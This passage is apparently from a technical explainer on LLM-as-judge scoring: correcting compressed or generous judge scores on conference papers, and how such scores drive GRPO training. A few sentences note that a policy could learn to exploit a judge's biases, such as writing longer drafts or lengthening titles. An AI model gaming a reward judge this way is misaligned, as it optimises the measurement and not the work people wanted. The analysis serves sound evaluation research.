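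The marking-down prompt told the model that reviewers' ratings usually average 5.0 to 5.5. It also told the model to form a preliminary rating and then usually lower it by about one point, or by up to two for noticeable weaknesses. This nearly eliminated the mean gap, but the Spearman correlation fell to 0.321, the lowest of the ten.

Almost all of the area chair prompt's improvement came from lowering the scores overall. The standard deviation of the gap, which a constant offset doesn't affect, barely changed, from 1.157 with the basic prompt to 1.153 with the area chair prompt. If the errors are roughly normal, subtracting 1.46 from every score under the basic prompt would have reduced the error to about 0.92, slightly better than the new instructions did. Neither result is much better than giving every paper the average human rating, which would have had an error of about 1.0 by a rough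 estimate from the study's other figures.

### Why level is easier to change than order

An instruction that applies to every paper can change the overall level of the scores without giving the model any new information about the papers. For example, an instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt will lower the scores of strong and weak papers alike. The order of the scores depends on differences between papers, so an instruction can improve it only by making the model take into account something it would otherwise ignore.

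The reviewer guidelines instructed the model to check proofs, ablations and baselines, and to lower its ratings when evidence was missing. With these guidelines, the Spearman correlation with human ratings rose only slightly, from 0.377 to 0.392.

A prompt can more easily worsen the order of the papers than improve it. The marking-down prompt added a decision about how much to subtract, and inconsistent decisions add noise. It also steered promising but imperfect papers towards ratings of 4 to 6, which left few whole numbers to distinguish most of the papers. Both are plausible reasons for the lower correlation, but the prompt changed several instructions at once, so the study can't separate their effects.

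The standard prompt had the highest correlation, 0.423, although it only asked for a balanced review and used a slightly different form. Its advantage may be partly luck, because Qin and colleagues picked it as the best of ten prompts on the same papers.

Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain why all ten correlations were so low, because a perfect judge would have reached about 0.8 given the reliability the study reports. Qin and colleagues also trained SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, to predict the mean human ratings. On papers it hadn't trained on, its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.607 with those means. The manuscripts therefore contain information about how reviewers ranked them that none of the prompts drew out, though some of it may concern reviewers' tastes, such as which topics they like.

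### Matching the mean and spread

Researchers can also leave the prompt alone and correct the scores afterwards. The simplest method gives them the same mean and standard deviation as the human ratings. If μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation, the rescaled score A′ is

A′ = aA + b

a = σ(H) / σ(A)

b = μ(H) − a × μ(A)

Suppose a judge's scores have a mean of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, while the human reviewers' mean ratings average 5.2 with a standard deviation of 1.2. Multiplying each of the judge's scores by 1.5 and subtracting 5 gives them the same mean and standard deviation as the human ratings, so scores of 6, 7 and 8 become 4, 5.5 and 7. This corrects, at least on average, both the judge's generosity and its habit of scoring within too narrow a range.

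It can't change the order. For any two papers,

A′₁ − A′₂ = a × (A₁ − A₂)

and a is positive, so whichever paper had the higher score still has it. Tied papers also stay tied, so the Spearman correlation doesn't change.

Matching the spread can increase the error. If the rescaled scores and the human means both have standard deviation σ and correlate at r, the average squared error is 2(1 − r)σ². Giving every paper the average rating produces an average squared error of σ², which is smaller whenever r is below 0.5, and all ten of DeepSeek's rank correlations were below 0.5. Setting a to r × σ(H) / σ(A) minimises the squared error, reducing it to (1 − r²)σ², but leaves the scores compressed. With a weak judge, researchers therefore have to choose between scores spread like human ratings and scores as close to them as possible.

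More flexible corrections have the same limitation. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 of them on human ratings of chatbot answers, summaries and dialogue, all on a five-point scale. The judges were GPT-5, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and two smaller models. The best method overall was quantile matching, which replaces a score at, say, the judge's 80th percentile with the rating at the 80th percentile of human ratings. It cut the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points. But the median Spearman correlation across all the methods and datasets was 0.494 both before and after correction. Even the methods that could have reordered the items did not change the correlation.

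These corrections need few human ratings. When Subasic and colleagues fitted a correction to all the available ratings instead of a tenth of them, the error fell by only 4.3%. In the same study, correction removed about 84% of the difference in error between GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20b, a much smaller OpenAI model. The small model is therefore a cheap substitute if only the level of the scores matters. Correction didn't change how the small model ranked items, so the result doesn't show that it ranks them as well as GPT-5 does.

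Rescaling can bring judges' scores closer together even when the judges are poor at identifying the better conversation. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) rescaled the scores of several small judges using 32 conversations whose participants had rated how well they went. They then applied the same correction to customer calls handled by AI systems or human agents. The average distance between the judges' score distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29, so the judges appeared to agree on the scale. But on pairs of calls that people had compared for task completion, none of the judges picked the better call more often than a rule that always chose the shorter one, which was right 65% of the time.

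### Differences that one correction leaves in place

A correction fitted to all papers can still be wrong for particular groups of them. After Qin and colleagues matched the mean and spread of each model's scores to the human ratings, the average gaps for papers on generative models and reinforcement learning were at most 0.11 points in either direction. In learning theory, all four models scored papers too low, by 0.36 to 0.62 points. In AI ethics, they scored papers too high and also ranked them less well.

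In learning theory, the models ranked papers in fairly good agreement with reviewers, but their scores for the group as a whole were lower than the reviewers' ratings. A separate correction for each area would close that gap. It would also change the order of papers from different areas, which a single correction can't do. But it needs enough human ratings in every area, and it assumes that a 6 from theory reviewers means the same as a 6 from ethics reviewers. The gap could arise because the models score theory papers too low, or because theory reviewers are more generous than others.

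Qin and colleagues also looked for manuscript features associated with a larger or smaller gap. For each feature, they compared the top third of papers with the bottom third, adjusting for research area, author characteristics and SciBERT's prediction of the human rating.

| Difference in mean gap, top third minus bottom third | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title length | +0.91 | +0.83 | +0.74 | +0.76 |
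| Formulas per 1,000 characters | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.29 |

All four models therefore gave papers with long titles higher scores, relative to the human ratings, than otherwise similar papers with short titles. Papers with many formulas got somewhat lower scores. Learning theory papers have the most formulas, but the comparison adjusts for area, so differences between areas don't fully explain the lower scores.

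These associations show where a single correction is likely to fail and which papers to check first. They don't show that lengthening a title would raise a paper's score, because a longer title may describe a different kind of paper. Similarly, formulas are part of a paper's content as well as its presentation. The gap is the difference between the model's score and the reviewers' score, so the models, the reviewers or both could be the cause. To test whether title length itself matters, researchers would need to change only the title and have the model score the paper again.

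### Averaging repeated calls

A model can give the same paper a 6 on one call and a 7 on the next. If each score is the model's long-run average for that paper plus independent noise, averaging k calls divides the variance of the noise by k. The average can also fall between whole numbers, so it can break ties. Unlike rescaling, averaging can improve the ranking of the papers.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested averaging on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. Each question has four answers, one of which is correct. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 and succeeds only if the correct answer scores higher than the other three. Lail and Markham also tried adding one sentence to the prompt about what mattered for that type of question. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning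 was valid and the final answer accurate.

| Accuracy | One call | One call, added criterion | Eight calls | Eight calls, added criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 74.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 74.1% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not reported | not reported | 84.8% | 85.8% |

The study's headline result is that criteria and averaging together raised accuracy by 13.5 points, from 72.3% to 85.8%. However, the first figure is from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the second is from Claude Haiku 4.5, so this compares two different models. For GPT-5.4 alone, the gain was 11.9 points, mostly from averaging. Averaging three calls gave about 70% of the benefit of averaging eight.

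Much of that benefit came from breaking ties. GPT-5.4's scores tied on 20.4% of questions with one call and 4.5% with eight, and ties counted as failures. Accuracy rose by 9.8 points while ties fell by 15.9, so if nothing else changed, about six in ten of the broken ties were resolved correctly, compared with the five in ten expected from tossing a coin between two tied answers. Averaging therefore recovered some information about which answer was better, but less than the rise in accuracy suggests.

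Lail and Markham describe these methods as controlling noise, not adding new judgement. Averaging over more calls brings the score closer to the model's long-run average for a paper, but it doesn't correct errors the model makes consistently. If, for example, 80% of the variance in a judge's single scores reflects stable differences between papers and the rest is noise between calls, averaging could raise a correlation of 0.42 with the human means to at most 0.42 / √0.8 = 0.47.

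### Why RewardBench 2 doesn't settle the question for manuscripts

RewardBench 2 has a correct answer for each question, so it doesn't measure agreement with peer reviewers' ratings. Its judges choose among four answers to the same question, and a wrong answer may contain a plain error, break a formatting rule or fail to refuse a harmful request. A reviewer has to rate different papers on one scale and weigh each paper's strengths against its flaws. The benchmark's texts are also short, averaging about 576 tokens (word pieces), while a conference paper has many thousands.

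The limited evidence from manuscripts is less encouraging. The flat scores Alharbi found were already averages of three calls per paper. In the ICLR 2024 study, the closest equivalent to an added criterion was the reviewer guidelines, which raised DeepSeek's Spearman correlation by 0.015. Both tests used older or cheaper models than the best now available, and Lail and Markham switched off their models' step-by-step reasoning, so neither result shows how averaging would affect a current reasoning model's scores for papers.

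### Averaging different models

Averaging scores from different models could cancel errors that one model repeats on every call, but only if the models make different errors. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares scores from two small 2024 models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with human ratings. The two models' scores correlated more strongly with each other (Pearson correlation of 0.531) than with the human ratings (0.275 and 0.340, respectively).

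Based on these figures, putting the two models' scores on the same scale and averaging them would give a correlation of 0.35 with the human ratings, barely better than Qwen alone. If the models had agreed with each other only as much as they agreed with people, the correlation would have been 0.42. Agreement between models is thus a poor sign that their scores match human ratings, and averaging the scores of several similar models may be little better than using the best one alone.

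### Using the whole distribution of scores

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Researchers usually keep only the score that the model writes, which tends to be the most likely one. The expected score uses all of the probabilities:

expected score = Σ s × p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of score s. Suppose that for one paper the probabilities of a 5, 6 and 7 are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and for another they are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The most likely score for both is 6, but the expected scores are 5.8 and 6.2. *TrustJudge*, a method for making judges more consistent, relies on this: *TrustJudge* (2025) shows that choosing the most likely score discards differences that the expected score keeps.

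Repeated calls estimate the same quantity, since the average of many sampled scores approaches the expected score. Reading the probabilities gives the expected score in a single call, but the model's provider has to make them available.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the expected score consistently did better than the most likely one, whether judges scored items singly, compared pairs or ranked lists. The advantage shrank when the model reasoned in writing first, because it then put nearly all the probability on one score. Leaving out the reasoning often improved performance, especially for the expected score. These tests used models from early 2025 or before, and newer models rely much more on reasoning.

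The expected score is most promising for judges that give nearly every paper the same whole number, because small differences in the probabilities they assign to each score may still separate the papers. It can't help if those differences are unrelated to quality.

### Comparing papers in pairs

Another way to avoid compressed scores is not to ask for scores. The judge reads two papers and chooses the better one, so it can't give both a 7. To turn many such choices into a ranking, researchers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each paper a strength θ and assumes that

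probability that paper i beats paper j = exp(θᵢ) / [exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)]

Two papers of equal strength each win half the time, and a paper that is stronger by 1 wins 73% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely, and the ranking follows from those strengths. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) argues that comparisons are also less sensitive to changes in the prompt or model that shift the whole scale.

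In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini rank 7,158 ICLR 2024 papers by comparing them with each other. When the model rated the papers instead, most ratings were 6 or 7. The papers it would have accepted on those ratings averaged 11.4 citations, not much more than the 8.6 for a random selection. The papers it ranked highest through comparisons averaged 20.0, about the same as the 19.4 for the papers ICLR accepted.

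Some of the improvement from comparing papers in pairs may come from averaging over far more model calls. Each rating was based on three model reviews of the paper and a further call to combine them, whereas the three million comparisons put each paper in more than 800 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the GPT-4o mini comparison system accepted 41% of the papers that ICLR accepted, which they describe as close to the consistency between two human committees. But ICLR accepted 31% of the papers in this set, so random choices would have matched 31%. The system and ICLR disagreed on 36.8% of papers, compared with 42.9% expected from random decisions. The system reduced disagreement by only a seventh relative to chance, while the second human committee at NeurIPS 2021 reduced it by about a third.

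Comparisons also didn't remove preferences for certain research areas. GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of learning theory papers, while ICLR accepted 50%. The four newer models erred in the same direction after rescaling. Compared with ICLR's choices, GPT-4o mini's top choices were also more concentrated in a few institutions and closer in topic to other papers.

*From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested two scoring systems and one comparison system on ICLR 2025 papers, using models from three companies. The table gives their Spearman rank correlations with the mean human ratings.

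| | OpenAI model | Google model | Zhipu model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (scores) | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| AgentReview (scores) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| PairReview (comparisons) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Comparisons varied less between models and clearly beat the weaker scoring system, but they didn't beat the best scores. Zheng and colleagues got better results by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to compare papers, which raised its correlation from 0.08 to 0.41. A larger model that other researchers had trained to give scores reached 0.40, so the training probably mattered more than the choice between scores and comparisons.

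Judges that compare two items also tend to favour the one shown first. In the study of conversations, two small models chose the first one about 90% of the time, and Züfle and colleagues found no clear advantage for comparisons over scores. Showing every pair in both orders, as King and Worthington did with reviews, removes the direct effect but doubles the number of comparisons.

### Fitting a small model to the judge's outputs

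Rescaling starts from one number per paper, so it can't reorder papers the way a correction based on several numbers can. If a judge scores a paper separately on soundness, originality and clarity, a regression can learn how much weight human reviewers give to each. A well-written but unsound paper can then fall below a badly written but sound one.

In *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, Jiang and Ng describe a reviewing system that searches for related work before it assesses a paper. The system gives seven scores, including originality, soundness of the experiments and clarity. They fitted a linear regression to predict human ratings from these scores, using 150 ICLR 2025 submissions, and tested it on another 147. The predicted ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with a single human reviewer's ratings, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers.

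Jiang and Ng conclude that the system is approaching human-level performance. It matches a typical reviewer on this measure, but a perfect judge would correlate with a single reviewer at about √0.41 = 0.64, so the system has a lot of room to improve. With only 147 test papers, the true correlation could easily be 0.1 higher or lower.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits small statistical models that predict human ratings from the probabilities a language model judge gives each score. With only a few human labels, these models did better than the raw judgements on every dataset and measure, averaged over the judges. An ordinary logistic regression did too, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from fitting to human ratings rather than from the particular model used.

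A fitted model can use only the information in the judge's outputs. If the judge misses a fatal flaw, its soundness score and its probabilities will both be too high, and no weighting of them will reveal the problem. The weights also reflect the reviewers who supplied the ratings, so a model fitted to one conference may need refitting for another. Jiang and Ng don't report how well the system would have done by giving an overall score directly, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.42 is due to the regression.

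## What happens in reinforcement learning when a judge's scores barely differ?

Correcting the average and spread of a judge's scores often makes no difference in reinforcement learning, because group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, already does this by comparing only outputs for the same prompt. A judge whose scores are all too high by the same amount therefore does no harm. A judge that gives almost every output the same score is a bigger problem, because equal scores provide no training signal and GRPO can amplify tiny random differences between scores.

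### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Suppose that a policy is learning to write research plans. For each prompt, GRPO goes through five steps:

1. The policy writes a group of drafts, often eight, in response to the same prompt.
2. The judge scores each draft, and the score is the draft's reward.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
4. It divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives each draft's advantage.
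5. It updates the policy so that drafts with positive advantages become more likely and drafts with negative advantages become less likely.

If rᵢ is the reward of draft i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update in step 5 tries to increase the group's average of

min[ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ]

where ρᵢ is the draft's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The clipping limits each update, because moving the probability by more than a fraction ε in the desired direction brings no further gain. Many versions also penalise the policy for drifting too far from the original model. In practice GRPO calculates the ratio for each token, but all the tokens in a draft share one advantage. A high score therefore makes the weak passages in a draft more likely as well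 as the strong ones.

### Eight drafts and five judges

The table shows how five judges might score the same eight drafts, listed from weakest to strongest, and what advantages GRPO would calculate.

| Judge | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Well spread | 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 | −1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1, 1.67 |
| 1.5 points more generous | 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 6.5, 7.5, 7.5, 8.5, 9.5 | the same |
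| Compressed, with decimals | 6.75, 6.85, 6.95, 6.95, 7.05, 7.05, 7.15, 7.25 | the same |
| Compressed, whole numbers only | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | all 0 |
| Compressed, with one stray point | 8, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 2.65, then −0.38 for the other seven |

The well-spread scores have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the best draft gets (8 − 5.5) / 1.5 = 1.67. Adding 1.5 points to every score also adds 1.5 to the mean, so subtracting the mean cancels the change.

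Compression alone is also harmless. The third judge's scores differ from each other by a tenth as much, but their standard deviation is also a tenth as large, so dividing by it gives the same advantages. This holds only because the judge is perfectly consistent and can give decimals, since its scores would all be 7 if they were rounded to whole numbers.

When every score is 7, the formula divides zero by zero. GRPO software usually sets the advantages to zero in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the policy learns nothing from the group's rewards. The computer time spent writing and judging the eight drafts is wasted.

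The last judge's scores do more harm to training. They have a mean of 7.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so the draft with the 8 gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33 = 2.65, and each of the others gets −0.125 / 0.33 = −0.38. If the extra point was noise, the policy learns to write more like the weakest draft in the group. An extra hundredth of a point would have produced the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the difference.

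The stray point also gets a larger advantage than the 1.67 that the best draft got from the judge with well-spread scores. A group of drafts that the judge scored almost identically can therefore influence the policy more than a group in which its scores separated good drafts from bad.

Random errors in the judge's scores partly cancel out over many groups of drafts, so they mainly make learning slower and less stable. If the errors follow a pattern, such as giving the occasional higher score to the longest draft, they don't cancel out, and the policy will learn to write longer drafts.

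### When generosity still matters

The generosity of judges such as Llama 3.3 70B would not be a problem for GRPO if they were equally generous to every draft in a group, meaning the drafts for one prompt. For example, a judge that is harsher on learning theory than on other subjects does no harm, because all the drafts in a group are about the same subject.

If a judge is more generous to some drafts in a group than to others, the difference doesn't cancel out when their scores are compared. Qin and colleagues found that four models were more generous to papers with long titles, relative to human reviewers. If the titles themselves cause this, a policy could raise its reward by lengthening them.

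A judge that overrates every draft by the same amount can still create ties at the top of the scale. If a judge adds three points to the well-spread scores above, the two best drafts would get 10 and 11, but on a ten-point scale both get 10. *QUEST* (2026) gives an example from training agents that write research reports. Its judge first marked each rubric criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The score was close to 1 in about half of all cases, which made it very hard to tell good reports from poor ones.

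How high the judge scores overall also matters if the reward depends on a pass mark. For example, a draft might get a reward of 1 if it scores at least 6, and 0 otherwise. With the well-spread judge, the four best drafts pass and get an advantage of 1, while the others get −1. If the judge scores every draft 1.5 points higher, six drafts pass with an advantage of 0.58, including two that had −1 before. If it scores them 3 points higher, all eight pass and the policy learns nothing from them.

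Many training set-ups combine the judge's score with another reward, such as whether a program passes its tests. If the two are simply added, a constant offset still cancels, but the spread of the judge's scores determines their influence. When the judge's scores vary far less than the other reward, they have little effect.

When the other reward is the same for every answer in a group, the judge's scores alone can determine the advantages. Suppose all eight programs in a group fail their tests, and the developer adds the judge's score with a weight of only 0.01. Seven programs get a reward of 0.07 and one gets 0.08, and the advantages are again −0.38 and 2.65. The small weight has no effect because GRPO divides it out. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives this result for agents that receive a small extra reward at each step. Changing the weight changes the advantages gradually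 only in groups where both rewards vary by similar amounts.

### A judge that almost always gave full marks

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, work out what a constant judge does when its score multiplies another reward. Their method, TraceLift, trains a policy to write the reasoning for a programming or mathematics problem. A second model, which training doesn't change, reads the reasoning and writes the answer. The reward for a piece of reasoning is

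reward = ½ × test result + ½ × judge's score × uplift

The test result is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The judge scores the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 1. The uplift is how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate. Han and colleagues estimate it by having the second model attempt the problem three times with the reasoning and three times without.

Let q be the chance of a correct answer with the reasoning and q₀ the chance without it, so that the uplift averages q − q₀. If the judge gives everything the same score c, the expected reward is

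½q + ½c(q − q₀) = ½(1 + c)q − ½cq₀

The last term is the same for all the reasoning written for one problem, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. The factor ½(1 + c) is positive and the same throughout the group, so it can't change the order of the expected rewards. The reasoning that most often leads to correct answers therefore has the highest expected reward, whatever c is. A judge that always gives 1 is no more useful than one that always gives 0.3, because both leave the order as the tests alone would give it.

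If the judge's scores do vary, their overall level also matters, because the reward multiplies them by the uplift. For a judge's score m and an uplift u, the part of the expected reward that differs within a group is proportional to (1 + m)u. Suppose one piece of reasoning has an uplift of 0.5 and a judge's score of 0.2, and another has an uplift of 0.4 and a score of 0.6. The results are 0.60 and 0.64, so the second, better-written piece gets the higher expected reward. If the judge adds 0.4 to both scores, both results are 0.80, and the two pieces get the same expected reward even though the gap between their scores hasn't changed.

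Han and colleagues also trained with a judge whose scores barely differed. They replaced TraceLift's usual judge, which is trained for the task, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from 2024, and gave it the same rubric. The new judge awarded full marks to 573 of 600 pieces of reasoning. The table shows how well the second model, also Qwen2.5-7B, did on four programming benchmarks after training with each reward.

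| Reward used in training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.5% |
| Test result only | 52.3% |
| Test result and prompted judge | 51.5% |
| Test result and trained judge | 54.9% |

The proof predicts that the prompted judge will do about as well as the test result alone. The judge clearly didn't help, since it did slightly worse, but the difference of about nine tasks out of 1,228 is too small to show that it did harm.

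A judge like this would also produce many groups in which only one score differs. If it scored drafts in groups of eight and its 4.5% of lower scores were distributed at random, all eight scores would be the same in 69% of groups, and exactly one would be lower in another 26%. Most of the groups that affected the policy would therefore do so because of a single draft.

These problems may be worse in training than in the studies of manuscripts. GPT-4o gave nearly the same scores to papers by many different researchers, and eight drafts that one policy writes for one prompt will usually be much more alike than those papers are.

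### Telling signal from noise

A spread in a judge's scores doesn't guarantee that it can tell drafts apart, because some or all of the spread may be noise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ArenaRL*. In one group of outputs from training, the scores varied about as much across the group as they did when the judge scored the same output repeatedly. The scores across the group already include the judge's noise, which means little of their spread can reflect real differences between the outputs.

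The researchers argue that the problem grows during training. As the policy improves, its outputs become more alike and their scores fall in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1. The judge's noise doesn't shrink as the scores converge, so dividing by the scores' ever smaller standard deviation magnifies that noise.

A developer can check for this before training. The check needs a sample of prompts with several outputs each, and a judge that scores every output several times with exactly the same settings. Then

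noise variance = average variance among repeated scores of the same output

total variance = average variance across the outputs for a prompt, using one score for each

signal variance = total variance − noise variance

signal-to-noise ratio = √(signal variance / noise variance)

The total variance has to be calculated from single scores because training normally scores each output only once. Averaging repeated scores first would understate the noise in the training rewards.

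Suppose that the total variance is 0.25 and the noise variance is 0.20. The signal variance is then only 0.05, and the ratio of the signal's standard deviation to the noise's is 0.5, even though the scores' overall standard deviation of half a point looks usable. A ratio of 1 means that real differences and noise are equally large. For a judge that scores at random, the ratio is about 0 however widely the scores vary.

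*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that noise in a judge's scores can give a good draft a negative advantage. If the noise is normally distributed and as large as the spread in the drafts' true quality (a ratio of 1), a draft that is truly one standard deviation better than its group's average gets a negative advantage about 16% of the time. If the noise is twice as large (a ratio of 0.5), this rises to about 31%. Averaging four independent scores for each draft halves the noise, which raises a ratio of 0.5 to 1, but it requires four times as much judging.

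The ratio is useful only for ruling out bad choices of judge model, prompt, or number of criteria per call. A judge that always scores the longer draft higher has an excellent ratio. A developer who picked the judge with the highest ratio might therefore get one that measures something easy and irrelevant, so developers also need to check the judge's scores against those of human experts.

Rescoring identical text also misses some of the noise. A judge set to give its most likely answer may give the same text the same score every time, but change the score when someone rewords a sentence without altering its meaning. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* counts such changes as judge error too. Scoring a few paraphrases of each output would reveal them.

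### Training without the division

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, so one solution is to skip that step. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that does this. The advantage is then the reward minus the group's average.

Without the division, the advantage of the draft with the stray 8 falls from 2.65 to 0.875, while the best draft in the well-spread group gets 2.5. The stray point now has about a third of the influence of a real difference of several points, instead of 1.6 times as much. The subtraction still cancels out any constant generosity in the judge's scores.

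The drawback is that compression now slows learning even without noise or rounding, in line with theorems about reward variance. The third judge in the table ranks the drafts perfectly, but its advantages range only from −0.25 to 0.25, a tenth of the well-spread judge's range. A higher learning rate can make up for this if the judge compresses all its scores equally. If the judge separates drafts well for some prompts and poorly for others, the policy will learn mostly from the prompts with well-separated drafts.

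Removing the division may be desirable. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that with the division, the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so the prompts with the least variation produce the noisiest updates. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested removing the division with a reward model, a model trained on human preferences to score answers. The policy's answers were better and more varied without the division. The division made little difference when the rewards were free of noise.

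Apart from noise, another reason to drop the division is that it can make a model's probabilities too extreme. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, with rewards based on what happened. With the division, the model's probabilities became steadily less accurate for this reason, although it picked the right outcome about as often.

Other results are less clear. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write long research answers, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. Before training, the policy scored 32.1 on a benchmark of research reports. When the judge gave each answer one overall score, ordinary GRPO raised the policy's benchmark score to 38.6 after one pass through the training data, but it fell back to 32.1 after the second. With Dr. GRPO, the policy scored 36.0 after the first pass and 37.4 after the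 second. Ordinary GRPO might have amplified noise as the policy's answers became more alike.

But when the judge scored each criterion of a rubric separately, ordinary GRPO beat Dr. GRPO by 42.8 to 37.0 after the first pass and by 41.2 to 37.5 after the second. Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, so some of these differences may be luck. Whether to divide by the standard deviation probably depends on how noisy the judge is, which is another reason to measure the noise first.

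### Ranking the drafts instead of scoring them

Requiring a judge to rank outputs prevents it from giving them all the same score. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe software in which a judge reads all the outputs in a group in one prompt and ranks them without ties. They say this suits GRPO better than separate scores, but don't report testing this. They also advise against using a judge hosted by an outside company during training, because the benefit is too small to justify the wait for its answers.

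A judge can still produce ties when it sees several outputs together. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model looked for the first error in each of several solutions at once. It sometimes strongly favoured giving every solution the same label, regardless of where the errors were.

Comparing each output with a fixed reference can also produce scores that barely differ. After its first judge gave too many full marks, *QUEST* tried scoring each report as a win, tie or loss against one by a stronger model. The policy was still much weaker than that model, so nearly every report lost and scored 0. The developers abandoned this method too. Comparing drafts within a group avoids the problem because they all come from the same policy.

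If drafts are strictly ranked and the reward depends only on rank, every group of eight gets the same set of advantages, from 1.53 for first place to −1.53 for last. When the drafts are equally good, their order is arbitrary, but it still affects the policy as strongly as any other order would. Strict ranking therefore removes ties but not noise, and it helps only if the judge compares drafts more accurately than it scores them.

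ArenaRL reports the largest gains from having the judge compare outputs instead of scoring them separately. It first compares each output with one that the policy wrote without random sampling, then uses the results to seed a knockout tournament. For eight outputs, this takes 14 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and the judge makes each comparison in both orders. On travel-planning tasks, the trained Qwen3-8B policy beat a reference answer 41.8% of the time. With ordinary GRPO and separate scores, it won 16.4% of the time, the same as before reinforcement learning.

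Ranking may not account for all of this gain. The tournament judge also saw the policy's reasoning and tool use, while the judge that gave separate scores saw only the final answer. The extra information could have made the tournament judge more accurate even if it had scored each answer separately.

Yang and colleagues' experiment is a fairer test because they used the same judge model, policy and training data throughout. They tried ten tournament designs, which differed in how many answers were compared in each match and how many times the tournament was repeated.

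| Source of the reward | After first pass | After second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric scores, ordinary GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Rubric scores, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Comparisons of every pair | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, average of ten designs | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournaments, best design | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The best tournament did clearly better than any scoring method, but it was chosen from ten designs by test results, which favours tournaments in the comparison. After the second pass, the average tournament design was only about a point ahead of GDPO, a variant that standardises the rewards for each criterion separately before combining them, so that a criterion with little spread still affects the total. Separate scores can therefore do nearly as well as comparisons if the algorithm accounts for differences in spread.

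The results were also erratic. One design scored only 41.2 after the first pass, then had the best result of all after the second. Each design had only one training run. The model that judged answers in training also graded the final test, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's biases would look better than it was.

Part of the benefit may come from calling the judge more often. A single tournament for eight answers took seven calls, while scoring them separately took eight. The model trained with single tournaments scored 42.4 after the first pass, no better than ordinary GRPO with rubric scores, but reached 50.2 after the second. Running the tournament three times took 21 calls and gave the best result of the first pass. Comparisons also made training slower. It took about 11 hours with separate scores, 60 to 73 hours with one to four tournaments per prompt, and 89 hours with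 every pair compared.

### Finer scales

Letting the judge use decimals, or calculating an expected score from the probabilities it assigns to each score, breaks most ties without comparing responses with each other. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can be arbitrarily small with decimals, so even a tiny difference gets full weight. With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation of a group of eight with both passes and failures is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division can't magnify one such group much more than another.

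*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a system that recommends lists of items. Its finer reward was the share of people who had named a recommended item, rather than a simple hit or miss. If one list in a group contained an item that 1 of 40 people had named and the other lists had no hits, that list received the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One small model's training broke down with this reward. Another, trained with a control on the length of its lists, did as well with it as with the hit-or-miss reward, so the finer reward can cause a breakdown but doesn't always.

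One compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which contains many groups. This keeps the size of the updates steady without inflating those from groups whose scores barely vary.

Whether finer scores help depends on how often they break ties correctly. In Lail and Markham's experiment, averaging seems to have broken ties correctly only slightly more often than chance. Under ordinary GRPO, a policy would learn as strongly from the wrongly broken ties as from the correctly broken ones.

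### Skipping tied groups

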